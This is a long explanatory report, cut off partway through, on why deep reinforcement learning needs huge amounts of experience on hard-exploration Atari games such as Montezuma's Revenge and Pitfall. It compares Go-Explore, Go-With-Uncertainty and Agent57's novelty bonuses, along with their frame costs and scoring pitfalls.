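# Why deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience on hard exploration problems

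## Hard exploration and how the cost of learning is counted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The field's best-known test is a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home video game console. Between 2019 and 2021, three systems, Go-Explore, Agent57 and MuZero, reached or passed human reference scores on most or all of the games. They used billions of frames per game (a frame is one screen image, and the games run at 60 frames a second), whereas people make progress on a new game within minutes.

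Sample efficiency describes how little interaction with an environment a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Deep reinforcement learning is least sample-efficient on hard exploration problems, where reward is so rare or misleading that random actions almost never find it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, May 2026) still described efficient autonomous exploration as a major unsolved problem.

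### How an agent learns

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here a game. At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move), and the environment produces a new observation and a numerical reward. An episode is one play of the game, from its start to its end or a time limit. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state of the game. Training aims for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk more by a discount factor γ just below 1.

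The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In a game with few states a program could keep these values in a table. Atari games have far too many states for that, so a network estimates the values from the screen. The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 is the standard example. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out the rule, training moves the network's estimate for an action towards this target:

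reward received + γ × (highest estimated value among the actions available next)

Points at the end of a sequence therefore raise the estimated value of the last action, then of the one before it, and so on back to the start. But until the agent scores, the rule has no points to pass back. To score for the first time, the agent has to try different actions. DQN does this by ε-greedy choice, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.

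### The Atari benchmark

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the console's games into reinforcement learning problems with a common interface. The agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. It has 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The software can also save a game's state and restore it later, which this report calls a reset. In most later work, one learning method must handle a set of 57 games without game-specific information. Agents usually choose one action every four frames, or 15 a second, and the environment repeats it in between.

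The games are flawed tests because the console had no source of randomness. The same actions from the start always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that does little more than replay and extend the best sequence it has found. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501. They then introduced sticky actions, which give each frame a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new choice. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Scores with and without sticky actions are therefore not directly comparable, which matters most on games where one exact route leads to the points.

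### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known of those games. The player guides a figure through a labyrinth whose first level has 24 rooms. In the first room, the figure must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, walk over the floor, jump a rolling skull and climb a third ladder to a key. The player scores no points until the figure reaches the key, and loses a life if it steps off a platform or touches the skull. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) includes the game in a set of ten on which progress has historically been slow.

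Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull, and up the last ladder. If random play passed each of these five stages one time in ten, it would pass them all one time in 100,000. They put the actual rate for uniformly random actions at about one reward in half a million steps. If a step is one four-frame action, that is roughly nine hours of play per key.

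Random play should find the key about once every nine hours, which is not long by the standards of this field, but ordinary agents have done worse. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a common learning algorithm of the time, consistently scored 0 after more than 200 million frames of training. Uniformly random play of that length should have found the key about a hundred times. One likely reason is that an agent in training stops acting randomly, because its network settles into habits before any reward has shaped them. In this case, the trained agent mostly died almost at once. Even if it had found the key a hundred times, that would have been a weak signal among some 50 million decisions.

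Reward of this kind is sparse. It can also be deceptive, meaning that following it leads away from the goal. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a household robot sent to a coffee machine. A reward only on arrival is sparse, since the robot must do many things right before it learns anything. A reward for every metre closer is frequent, but it may lead the robot into a dead end that points towards the machine. In the Atari game Tennis, the early learning agents of Bellemare and colleagues did worse than a policy of never serving, because a player who never serves loses no points, while winning one takes fairly elaborate behaviour. Another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, has a dead end with a reward in it, and the agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) kept getting stuck there for several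 episodes after collecting the reward once.

Hard exploration is distinct from long-term credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many past actions earned a reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the game Skiing as the standard example of long-term credit assignment. The agent learns its time only at the bottom of the slope, and that time includes a five-second penalty for each gate it missed. Any agent that gets down the hill receives this signal, but it lacks a way to connect the signal with a gate it missed near the top.

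### Why random exploration fails

A toy problem isolates the exploration difficulty. Take a chain of *n* steps with *A* actions at each, of which exactly one is right. The right action moves the agent one step along, a wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward lies at the end of the chain. An agent that acts at random gets through with probability

(1/A) × (1/A) × … × (1/A) = A⁻ⁿ

and so needs Aⁿ episodes on average before its first success. With two actions and 20 steps that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 episodes. Each further step doubles the figure, and at 40 steps it passes a trillion. With all 18 Atari actions, five exact choices in a row already cost about 1.9 million attempts, and five choices take a third of a second.

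*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) points out that an agent with no reward information and no deliberate way of exploring acts uniformly at random until it first reaches the end, so learning does not help it get there. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) attribute the wasted experience to what they call dithering, which is mixing random actions into whatever currently looks best. A dithering agent ignores how uncertain it is about each action, so it retries actions it already knows to be poor as readily as ones it knows nothing about. In their alternative, deep exploration, the agent takes several unrewarding steps in a row to reach a state where it will learn something.

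The chain is a worst case, and real games are easier to explore. Reaching the key may take a hundred actions or more, and if each had to be one exact choice out of 18, random play would not find it in the lifetime of the universe. Random play finds the key every half a million steps because most moments in the game tolerate many different actions, and only a few passages, such as the jump over the skull, demand precision. Even the chain can be easy if it has a simple pattern. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes a version in which the right action is the same at every step. A neural network soon generalizes that action to every position and solves the whole chain at once. The full exponential difficulty returns only when the designer picks the right action at random for each position. How much an agent needs to explore therefore depends on what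 it can carry over from one situation to another, and the randomized chain measures how much exploration it needs when it can carry over nothing.

### Algorithms that seek the unknown

Even without any such structure, an agent can avoid exponential learning time by recording what it has tried at each position of the chain and always preferring an untried action to one that ended the episode. Each failure then permanently rules out one wrong action. With two actions and 20 positions there are only 20 wrong actions, so the agent reaches the reward within 21 episodes, while random play takes about a million on average.

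*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) turned this idea into a general algorithm called E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and in a state with too few trials it takes the action it has tried least. A state becomes "known" once the agent has enough trials there to estimate reliably where each action leads. The agent builds a partial model of the environment from the known states, plus one extra state that represents all the others. It then uses the model to compute one plan that maximizes reward within the known states and another that maximizes the chance of reaching the extra state.

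The proof rests on a lemma that at least one of the two plans must be good. If no policy confined to known states comes close to the best possible return, the best policy must earn part of its return in unknown states, so some policy leaves the known states with reasonable probability. Each excursion adds to the visit count of some unknown state. Because there are finitely many states, the excursions eventually end, and the total experience they require is polynomial in the number of states.

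Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares how the number of trials grows on a chain where a wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. With S states and A actions, random exploration needs on the order of Aˢ trials, E3 needs on the order of S²A, and a later algorithm, delayed Q-learning, needs on the order of SA. For 20 states and two actions, these are about a million, 800 and 40. The figures leave out constants, logarithms and the desired accuracy, so they show only rates of growth. In Kearns and Singh's own bound, the number of visits needed to make a state "known" grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

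Optimism gives similar guarantees with a simpler method. An optimistic agent assigns a high value to anything it has not tried enough, so it explores by maximizing return as usual. It then either gets the return it expected or learns that its estimate was too high and lowers it. One version adds a bonus of β/√N to the value of an action in a given state, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action there and β sets the bonus's strength. This is an early form of intrinsic reward, which is added to the environment's reward when the agent reaches something new.

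Both approaches assume that the agent can tell which state it is in and can visit the same state many times. Kearns and Singh acknowledged that their agent observes the true state and that their analysis does not address state spaces too large to enumerate. Atari games meet neither condition. A single screen does not show which way an object is moving, so programmers commonly feed the network several recent frames together. The console's memory holds only 1,024 bits, but these have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible settings, a number with more than 300 digits. Most of these settings never occur in play, but those that do are still far too many to list. Exhaustive search is impractical even with a perfect simulator. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead through all 18 actions at every frame would take about 10⁷⁵ steps.

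The counts fail because an agent in a large domain rarely sees the same state twice, so the count for almost any state is zero, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. For example, a screen counts as new if a skull is two pixels further left. If everything is new, a bonus for novelty doesn't help the agent choose where to explore. The agent needs a way to judge which differences matter, and the theory of E3 and optimism does not supply one. The theory therefore shows that an agent can in principle avoid needing exponential amounts of experience, but not how an agent that sees only images could do so.

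### The human-normalised score

Atari games score on very different scales. Pong runs from −21 to 21, while scores in Chopper Command can reach 999,900. Researchers therefore convert each result into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play is then 0% and the reference human tester is 100%, so an agent's percentage depends heavily on which human is chosen. When they introduced the benchmark, Bellemare and colleagues had a beginner play a few of the games. On H.E.R.O., random play scored 712, the beginner 6,087 and one of their learning agents 6,459, which gives the agent 107%. On Seaquest, the figures were 108, 156 and 665, which gives 1,160%. The Seaquest percentage is so high because the beginner barely beat random play, which made the denominator tiny, and not because the agent had mastered the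 game.

Later work uses a fixed set of stronger reference scores, but the difficulty remains. Ecoffet and colleagues list an average human score of 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge and a human world record of 1.2 million, about 250 times as high. Fan (2021) argues in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that, because of such gaps, a score above 100% does not justify the word "superhuman". Summarizing results over all 57 games adds further distortions. A few enormous scores can dominate the mean, and the median can be high even when an agent fails completely on a minority of games, such as the hard exploration games. A capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%, so very high scores on easy games cannot offset failure on hard ones, but it also doesn't show how far above 100% an agent scored.

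### Frames, hours and episodes

None of these scores measures how much play went into them, so papers report that separately, in frames. At 60 frames a second, an hour of play is 216,000 frames and a day is 5.184 million. A common time limit for an episode is 108,000 frames, or half an hour.

| Frames | Decisions, at one per four frames | Continuous play | Fewest possible episodes, at a limit of 108,000 frames |
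|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 50 million | 39 days | 1,852 |
| 1 billion | 250 million | 193 days | 9,260 |
| 20 billion | 5 billion | 10.6 years | 185,000 |
| 100 billion | 25 billion | 53 years | 926,000 |

The 200 million frames in the top row became standard because DQN used that number. Before that, experimenters counted episodes. The 2012 protocol gave each agent 5,000 training episodes of at most five minutes. Machado and colleagues explain that the field stopped counting episodes because doing so exaggerated the lead of agents that improved early. In many games a better player survives longer, so those agents also received more training data than their rivals. They also recommend counting the frames that pass while an action repeats. Otherwise an agent that chooses an action every fourth frame would seem to have played a quarter as long as it did.

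Papers now seldom report the number of episodes, and readers can't calculate it exactly from the number of frames. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of episodes, which assumes that every game ran to the time limit. If games lasted a minute on average, 20 billion frames would be about 5.6 million episodes. The time limit also varies between experiments. The Go-Explore experiments on Montezuma's Revenge used a limit of 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours, which lowers the minimum for 20 billion frames to 50,000 episodes.

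The choice of unit can change which of two experiments appears to use more experience. A million episodes of random play on the 20-step chain contain only about 2.1 million decisions, because most episodes fail within a step or two. At four frames per decision, that is about 8.4 million frames, or under two days of play, compared with 200 million frames of Atari.

The number of frames measures how much an agent interacts with the game, but not how much computation it uses. Fan holds that the count should include any frames an agent uses to plan inside the real game's simulator, since these are as much experience of the game as ordinary play is. But an agent can make millions of predictions between two moves with a learned model, a network trained to forecast what follows from an action, without adding a frame to its total.

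## The case that agents fail to remember and return: Go-Explore

By 2018, researchers had spent several years giving agents bonuses for novelty, and the best such agent averaged about 11,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall, an Atari game with 255 rooms and only 32 treasures, no agent had scored above zero unless it could copy a human demonstration or play a version of the game without randomness. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced an algorithm that did far better on both games. Stanley and Clune argued that earlier agents had found promising places but had forgotten them or failed to get back.

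### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) splits this explanation into two faults. Detachment means losing track of places worth exploring from. Derailment happens when an agent's exploratory actions stop it from returning to a place it has already reached.

The Go-Explore paper illustrates detachment with an agent that starts every episode between the entrances to two mazes. A novelty bonus draws it halfway through the west maze. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, which is just as new, and it explores that one to the end. As its network trains on the east maze, it loses what it had learned about the west one (catastrophic forgetting). The agent would have to learn the western route again from scratch, but that route is no longer novel, so no bonus leads it back. Letting the bonus grow back over time doesn't solve the problem,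 since the same thing can happen again. A large enough store of old experience might preserve the route, but training on very large stores tends to be unstable.

Derailment happens because most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do. Suppose a route takes 100 exact actions and the agent gets 5% of its actions wrong because it is exploring. It will complete the route about once in 170 attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the agent completes the route 90% of the time, but once it arrives it tries something new only once in a thousand decisions, or about once a minute. Many experimenters start with a high rate of random actions and lower it during training, so the agent becomes able to reach distant places at about the time it stops exploring them.

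Ideally, an agent would act predictably in familiar states and randomly in new ones. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues doubted that a network would learn this by itself, because networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data.

Both faults were hypotheses about why other algorithms failed. Go-Explore removes both at once, so its success alone cannot show how much each one matters.

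### How the archive works

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has visited and a way to return to each. It cannot store every screen separately, so it groups similar screens into cells. In the 2019 version, the program turns the screen grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and reduces the number of brightness levels to eight. Screens that produce the same reduced image belong to the same cell, so a small change, such as a skull moving two pixels to the left, usually doesn't create a new cell.

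The right amount of shrinking differs between games. If the picture is too coarse, everything falls into one cell and nothing is ever new. If it is too fine, almost every frame becomes a cell and the archive grows unmanageable. The 2021 version therefore adjusts the width, height and number of brightness levels as it runs. It tries out settings on a sample of recent frames and keeps the one with the highest value of

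H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the setting produces and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells, and equals 1 when every cell holds the same number of frames.

The archive begins with only the start of the game. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, giving each a weight of 1/√(times seen + 1), where "times seen" counts the earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell.
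2. It returns to that cell by a reset, loading the saved state of the game.
3. It takes 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, with the saved state and the actions that led there. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, it replaces the old entry.

A round lasts at most 400 frames, or just under seven seconds of play. Actions tend to repeat, so the character keeps moving in one direction for about 20 actions at a time instead of jittering on the spot. This phase uses no neural network.

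The weight in step 1 has nearly the same form as the count-based novelty bonus β/√N, but Go-Explore uses it to choose where to start exploring, not to train a policy. A cell keeps its weight and saved state even if the program doesn't return to it for a billion frames, which prevents detachment. The reset restores that state exactly, so no exploratory action can derail the return.

In the 20-step chain with two actions, each position the agent reaches becomes a cell. A random action from the furthest cell is right half the time, so each step takes two tries on average and the whole chain takes about 40. Random play from the start takes about a million episodes. Because the agent keeps its progress, the average tries for each step add up instead of multiplying, so the total grows as A × n instead of Aⁿ. By the same reasoning, the 100,000 attempts estimated for the five stages of Montezuma's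 first room would fall to about 50.

The figure of 40 applies when the program always starts from the furthest cell. If it chose evenly among all the cells in the archive and took one action each time, it would need about 420 tries, still far fewer than a million. Recording failed actions solves the chain in similarly few tries, but only if the agent can recognise each position, which the cells make possible on Atari.

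### Turning a route into a policy

The exploration phase plays without sticky actions, so it produces only a fixed list of joystick moves, which would fail if one move came late. A second phase, robustification, uses the list as a demonstration to train a network that can play the game under sticky actions.

Go-Explore borrows the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn Montezuma's Revenge from a single human demonstration. The agent starts near the end of the demonstration, where the next reward is only a few moves away. It trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, until it scores at least as much from that point as the demonstration did. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and training repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. At each stage the agent has only a short new stretch to learn, because it has already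 learned to play what follows, so it never has to find a distant reward by chance.

In 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues found that only 40% of attempts succeeded with a single demonstration that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. With ten demonstrations, each from a separate exploration run, all five attempts succeeded.

The agent is trained to score points rather than to copy the demonstration, so it can skip detours and score higher than the demonstration did. On Montezuma's Revenge, the routes found during exploration averaged 24,758 points, and the trained policies averaged 43,791. Part of that gain comes from having ten demonstrations, since the agent can follow the best of them. Training can also lower the average score, which fell from 13,385 to 7,588 on Gravitar and from 3,074 to 2,281 on Venture.

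### Scores and full cost

In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for 11 games that were hard to explore or on which earlier agents had scored below people. All 11 policies beat the average human score under sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall they also tried cells with domain knowledge, meaning facts about the game that a programmer supplies. These cells record the room and the character's position, and on Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys it is carrying. Short hand-written programs read this information from the screen during exploration, but the final network receives only pixels as input.

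| Game and type of cell | Score of trained policy | Frames per exploration run | Frames of robustification | Total with ten exploration runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken screen | 43,791 | 2 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Pitfall, shrunken screen | 6,954 | 2 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
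| Pitfall, domain knowledge | 102,571 | 1 billion | 15 billion | 25 billion |

Each final policy draws on ten exploration runs, so the last column counts all ten plus the robustification run. For the first row, the total is 30 billion frames, or nearly 16 years of continuous play, compared with 12 billion if only one exploration run were counted. The total excludes the frames that a reset skips. Stanley and Clune reported that Go-Explore solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster by loading saved states than by replaying the moves that led to each cell.

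Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore's Pitfall policy scores only about 8% above the human average of 6,463. With domain knowledge, its Montezuma's Revenge policy beats the human world record, but the levels after the third are nearly identical, so much of that score comes from repeating the same level well. One agent often passed 40 million points when the researchers removed the time limit.

The exploration phase also found a bug in which a certain sequence of moves keeps the figure in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points continue to appear. In 2019, 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level got their highest score this way, and the researchers had to filter out those routes before training.

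### A robot arm with a control group

Go-Explore differed from its rivals on Atari in so many ways that their relative scores are weak evidence about detachment and derailment. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. The cells recorded the rough position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the state of any door and latch.

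Plain PPO found no reward in a billion frames (a frame in this experiment is one action, and the arm takes 12.5 actions a second). Go-Explore's exploration phase ran for 20 million frames, or about 19 days of arm movement, and found a way to fill every shelf. Robustification then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. This second phase used nearly all the interaction, taking up to two billion frames in the successful runs.

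The most informative control combined PPO with a count-based novelty bonus. It used the same cells as Go-Explore, so it had the same hand-written description of what mattered. It still found no reward in two billion frames, a hundred times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used.

The researchers then looked at where 20 of the control runs had got stuck. All 20 had discovered how to grasp the object, but in 18 of them the agent had grasped it less than a tenth as often as it had merely touched it, although grasping earned some of the highest bonuses available. This failure to return to a valuable state is what derailment predicts, and it counts against the idea that the agents simply lacked curiosity.

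The experiment does not completely isolate the cause, because the control also had no resets. An agent that can load a saved grasp does not need to learn how to grasp before it explores what comes next. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that remembers states and returns to them through its own actions, without resets.

### Do the resets do the work?

After the 2018 announcement, critics pointed out that Go-Explore had explored a game with no randomness, while most competing agents had to cope with randomness throughout training. The first tests of its trained policies were also fairly easy, adding only up to 30 idle actions at the start of each game. In 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues repeated the tests with sticky actions added. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge was 43,763, compared with 35,410 in the announcement, though they had also trained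 on ten demonstrations instead of four.

The Go-Explore paper defends resetting the simulator to saved states on practical grounds. Reinforcement learning needs so much experience that most applications will train in a simulator anyway, and programmers can save and restore a simulator at will. The paper argues that there is no reason in principle to require randomness during exploration if the final policy can handle it. It accepts that some problems have no simulator, and proposes separate benchmarks for problems with and without one.

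They also described how their method could fail. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy road, with a bridge some distance away. In a simulator with saved states, the search will find some lucky sequence of steps between the cars. That route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the safer route in the archive. No policy can then learn to follow it, because the traffic is different every time. The researchers did not find this to be a serious obstacle on Atari.

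The stronger reply was a policy-based variant from 2021 that uses no resets. A network receives the screen and a target cell, and learns to move the character to that cell. Sticky actions are on throughout training. Giving the network a distant cell as its target worked poorly, so the program gives it the cells along the recorded route one at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches and 3 for the last. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, the program gradually makes its actions more random. This addresses derailment directly, because the agent explores on the way only when it is stuck.

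The policy-based variant averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores are well above the human averages, so remembering and returning can work without resets. But with the same kind of domain knowledge, the version with resets scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. Part of that gap may come from shorter training, since the policy-based agents used about half as many frames in total and their scores were still rising.

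Having a network in the exploration phase also helped the agent find new cells. After reaching a cell, the agent either took random actions or used the network to aim for further cells. Both methods found new cells equally fast at the start of training, but by the end the agent had found about four times as many by aiming as by acting randomly. This is because a network that has learned to cross one kind of obstacle can cross others like it, while an agent taking random actions has to get past each one by luck.

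### Do the hand-made cells do the work?

Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based variant only with domain-knowledge cells, so those tests do not answer the other half of the objection. Their results suggest the cells matter a great deal. In the 2019 experiments, exploration with cells based on a shrunken screen solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge after an average of 640 million frames, excluding the 43% of runs that had not solved it by 1.2 billion. With domain-knowledge cells, the average was 57.6 million frames, or 11 days of play.

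The difference was even larger on Pitfall, where the fixed 11-by-8 picture led the search to about 22 rooms and no treasure, while domain-knowledge cells led it to all 255 rooms and routes worth an average of 70,264 points. Many rooms in Pitfall look identical, so no picture of the current screen can tell them apart, however detailed it is. The hand-written program distinguishes them by counting the rooms the figure has passed through, so it supplies a memory and a map as well as a judgement about which details matter. With the adjustable pictures of 2021, the search did find treasure, but the resulting policies scored about a fifteenth of what domain knowledge made possible.

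An archive's usefulness therefore depends on its rule for what counts as a different place, and in Go-Explore's best results a person supplied that rule. Mhammedi and Cohan describe Latent Go-Explore, which tries to learn the rule instead and did slightly better than the original on both games. They note a circular problem with this approach, because a program needs varied experience to learn a good description of the game and needs a good description to gather varied experience. Latent Go-Explore's developers also measured only exploration and did not train policies from the routes.

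### Choosing where to return

Even with good cells and free resets, Go-Explore must still choose which cell to return to. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) changes only this choice. Go-Explore's usual weights depend mainly on how often the program has visited or chosen each cell, and on whether neighbouring cells are missing from the archive. They don't reflect the overall shape of the explored area, so an unopened room surrounded by explored corridors gets no special priority. TopoExplore uses homology, a branch of mathematics that detects holes in shapes, to find unentered regions surrounded by cells in the archive. It adds weight to the cells around each hole, with more for larger holes. Each failed attempt reduces a cell's share of this added weight, and after enough failures the program treats the region as sealed.

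Carlson compared TopoExplore and Go-Explore on 189 small two-dimensional test worlds, with a limit of a million steps each. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 worlds and Go-Explore in 152. In the worlds where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore 186,000. Ordinary learning agents did far worse, with PPO finding the goal in three worlds and PPO with a common novelty bonus in four. As with the robot arm, those agents had no resets, so the result supports the combination of the archive and resets rather than either one alone.

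The extra term made no clear difference to the score on Montezuma's Revenge. Carlson used domain-knowledge cells and 60 million frames of exploration. In 50 paired runs, the median score was 27,500 points for TopoExplore and 30,000 for Go-Explore, a difference well within chance (p = 0.70). The situation the method looks for, in which the archive surrounds a room the agent has not yet entered, arose in only 7 of 100 runs. In those runs, the agent usually got into the room sooner than in the matching run without the term.

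### Searching without cells

Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google, have since removed the cells altogether. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), searches with 128 copies of the game in four groups. On Montezuma's Revenge, each copy plays 5 to 15 random steps at a time, mostly repeating one action. The program then picks the surviving copy with the most points in each group as the winner. Points are rare, so many copies usually tie, and the program chooses the one whose screen is least familiar. To judge familiarity, it trains a network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error falls as a screen becomes more common.

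Copies that have lost a life are reset to the winner's position. If every copy in a group dies, they all restart from earlier saved positions. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position, and groups with fewer points than the best group join it. The familiarity network thus replaces the archive's visit counts, so no one has to define cells. The method also doesn't require training a policy to seek the novelty that the network measures.

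Mhammedi and Cohan show why this can work with an example much like the chain. At each of D junctions one branch leads on and the other leads into a trap, where two thirds of the copies die at every further step. A single random walker gets through with probability 2⁻ᴰ. In a population, survivors replace the dead. If a fraction x of the copies is on the right path before a step, the expected fraction after it is

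3x / (2(1 + 2x))

This fraction starts at 1 and settles at 1/4, so about a quarter of a large enough population stays on the right path however long it is. The number of steps the search takes then grows only slightly faster than D. The result depends on the traps killing copies soon after they make a mistake. If the traps killed no copies, the fraction would halve at every junction and the number of steps would again grow exponentially.

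GowU explored with sticky actions for 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on Pitfall and Venture. The researchers then trained policies with a version of the backward algorithm, using ten demonstrations for each.

| Game | Go-Explore policy, no domain knowledge | GowU, routes found in exploration | GowU policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
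| Pitfall | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

On Pitfall, GowU matches the result Go-Explore achieved with domain knowledge, which weakens the claim that a search needs hand-made cells. When the researchers had GowU pick winners at random among the survivors, it did not complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, so resets were not enough without a good way of choosing where to return.

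GowU still got some help from its designers. In Pitfall, they switched off the 20-minute timer during exploration and treated any loss of points as a death. In Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote a detector for a bug that would have trapped the search in an endless loop of rewards. Some of the best policies on that game also gain time by waiting for the key in the first room to reappear, which the rules allow. The method still depends on resets, which can preserve a lucky step across the busy road even when the game is random.

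The total experience needed has fallen much less than the experience needed for exploration. Ten exploration runs on Montezuma's Revenge take 4 billion frames, compared with 20 billion for Go-Explore, but training the policy takes another 15 to 20 billion, for a total of 19 to 24 billion frames, or at least ten years of play. The gap between exploration and training is even wider in one of the researchers' robotics tasks, where a simulated hand must pick up a ball and carry it to a target. Half of the searches succeeded within 70,000 frames, while the median training run took 222 million. In these experiments, the agent has a complete route to the reward before its network begins to learn, and most of the experience goes into learning to follow that route reliably from the screen.

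## The case for curiosity at large scale: Agent57

Agent57, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in March 2020, plays every episode from the start instead of loading a saved state of the game. It earns an intrinsic reward for reaching situations that are new to it. The argument behind it is that a single agent can master every Atari game, given enough experience, if it is rewarded for novelty and can choose how much to explore.

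"A single agent" here means one learning method with one set of settings, which DeepMind trained separately on each game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted it to succeed on every game, because an agent can have a high mean or median score and still fail completely on a few. Average scores had risen steeply since 2012, but the newest agents still failed on the same few games as the oldest.

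### From counting to predicting

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√N, where N counts earlier visits, and it fails on Atari because almost every screen is new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, a program that estimates how probable a screen is, given the screens it has seen so far. Call the screen's probability ρ before the model sees it and ρ′ just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would equal N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives

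N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen whose probability rises from 1/1,000 to 2/1,001 therefore has a pseudo-count of 1, and a rise from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001 gives a pseudo-count of 100. The density model gives similar screens similar probabilities, so a small change such as a skull moving two pixels no longer resets the count to zero. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with further crossings, even though the cars' positions differed each time. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

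The method depends on the quality of its density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examined how much a better model would improve exploration, and noted that the theory also requires the model to learn more slowly as training goes on. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the density model altogether in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their bonus is the error a trained network makes in predicting the output of a network with fixed random weights, a measure of familiarity later used in GowU. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they trained the predicting network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

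Predicting the output of a random network seems less natural than predicting the next screen, but it avoids errors caused by unpredictable screens. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen may never leave a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the static. This is the noisy-television problem. A random network's output depends only on the current screen, with no element of chance, so a second network can in principle learn to match it.

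Burda and colleagues also let the novelty return carry on into the next episode after a game ended. If a "game over" cut off future novelty rewards, the agent would become too cautious to try a dangerous jump that might lead somewhere new. The return from points still stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could keep collecting an early reward and dying to restart the game.

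After 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of play, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Agents that never saw the score still found more than half the rooms. In the best setting, four of five such runs reached 6,700 points at some stage, above the human average. They did not keep scoring that well, because picking up the same objects stopped being new.

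### Never Give Up

A bonus that fades over the whole of training gives the agent no reason to go back through a familiar room to an unexplored one, which is the fault that Go-Explore's developers call detachment. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed a bonus that partly renews itself at the start of every episode:

intrinsic reward = episodic novelty × min(max(lifelong novelty, 1), 5)

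The agent trains on the game's reward plus β times this intrinsic reward.

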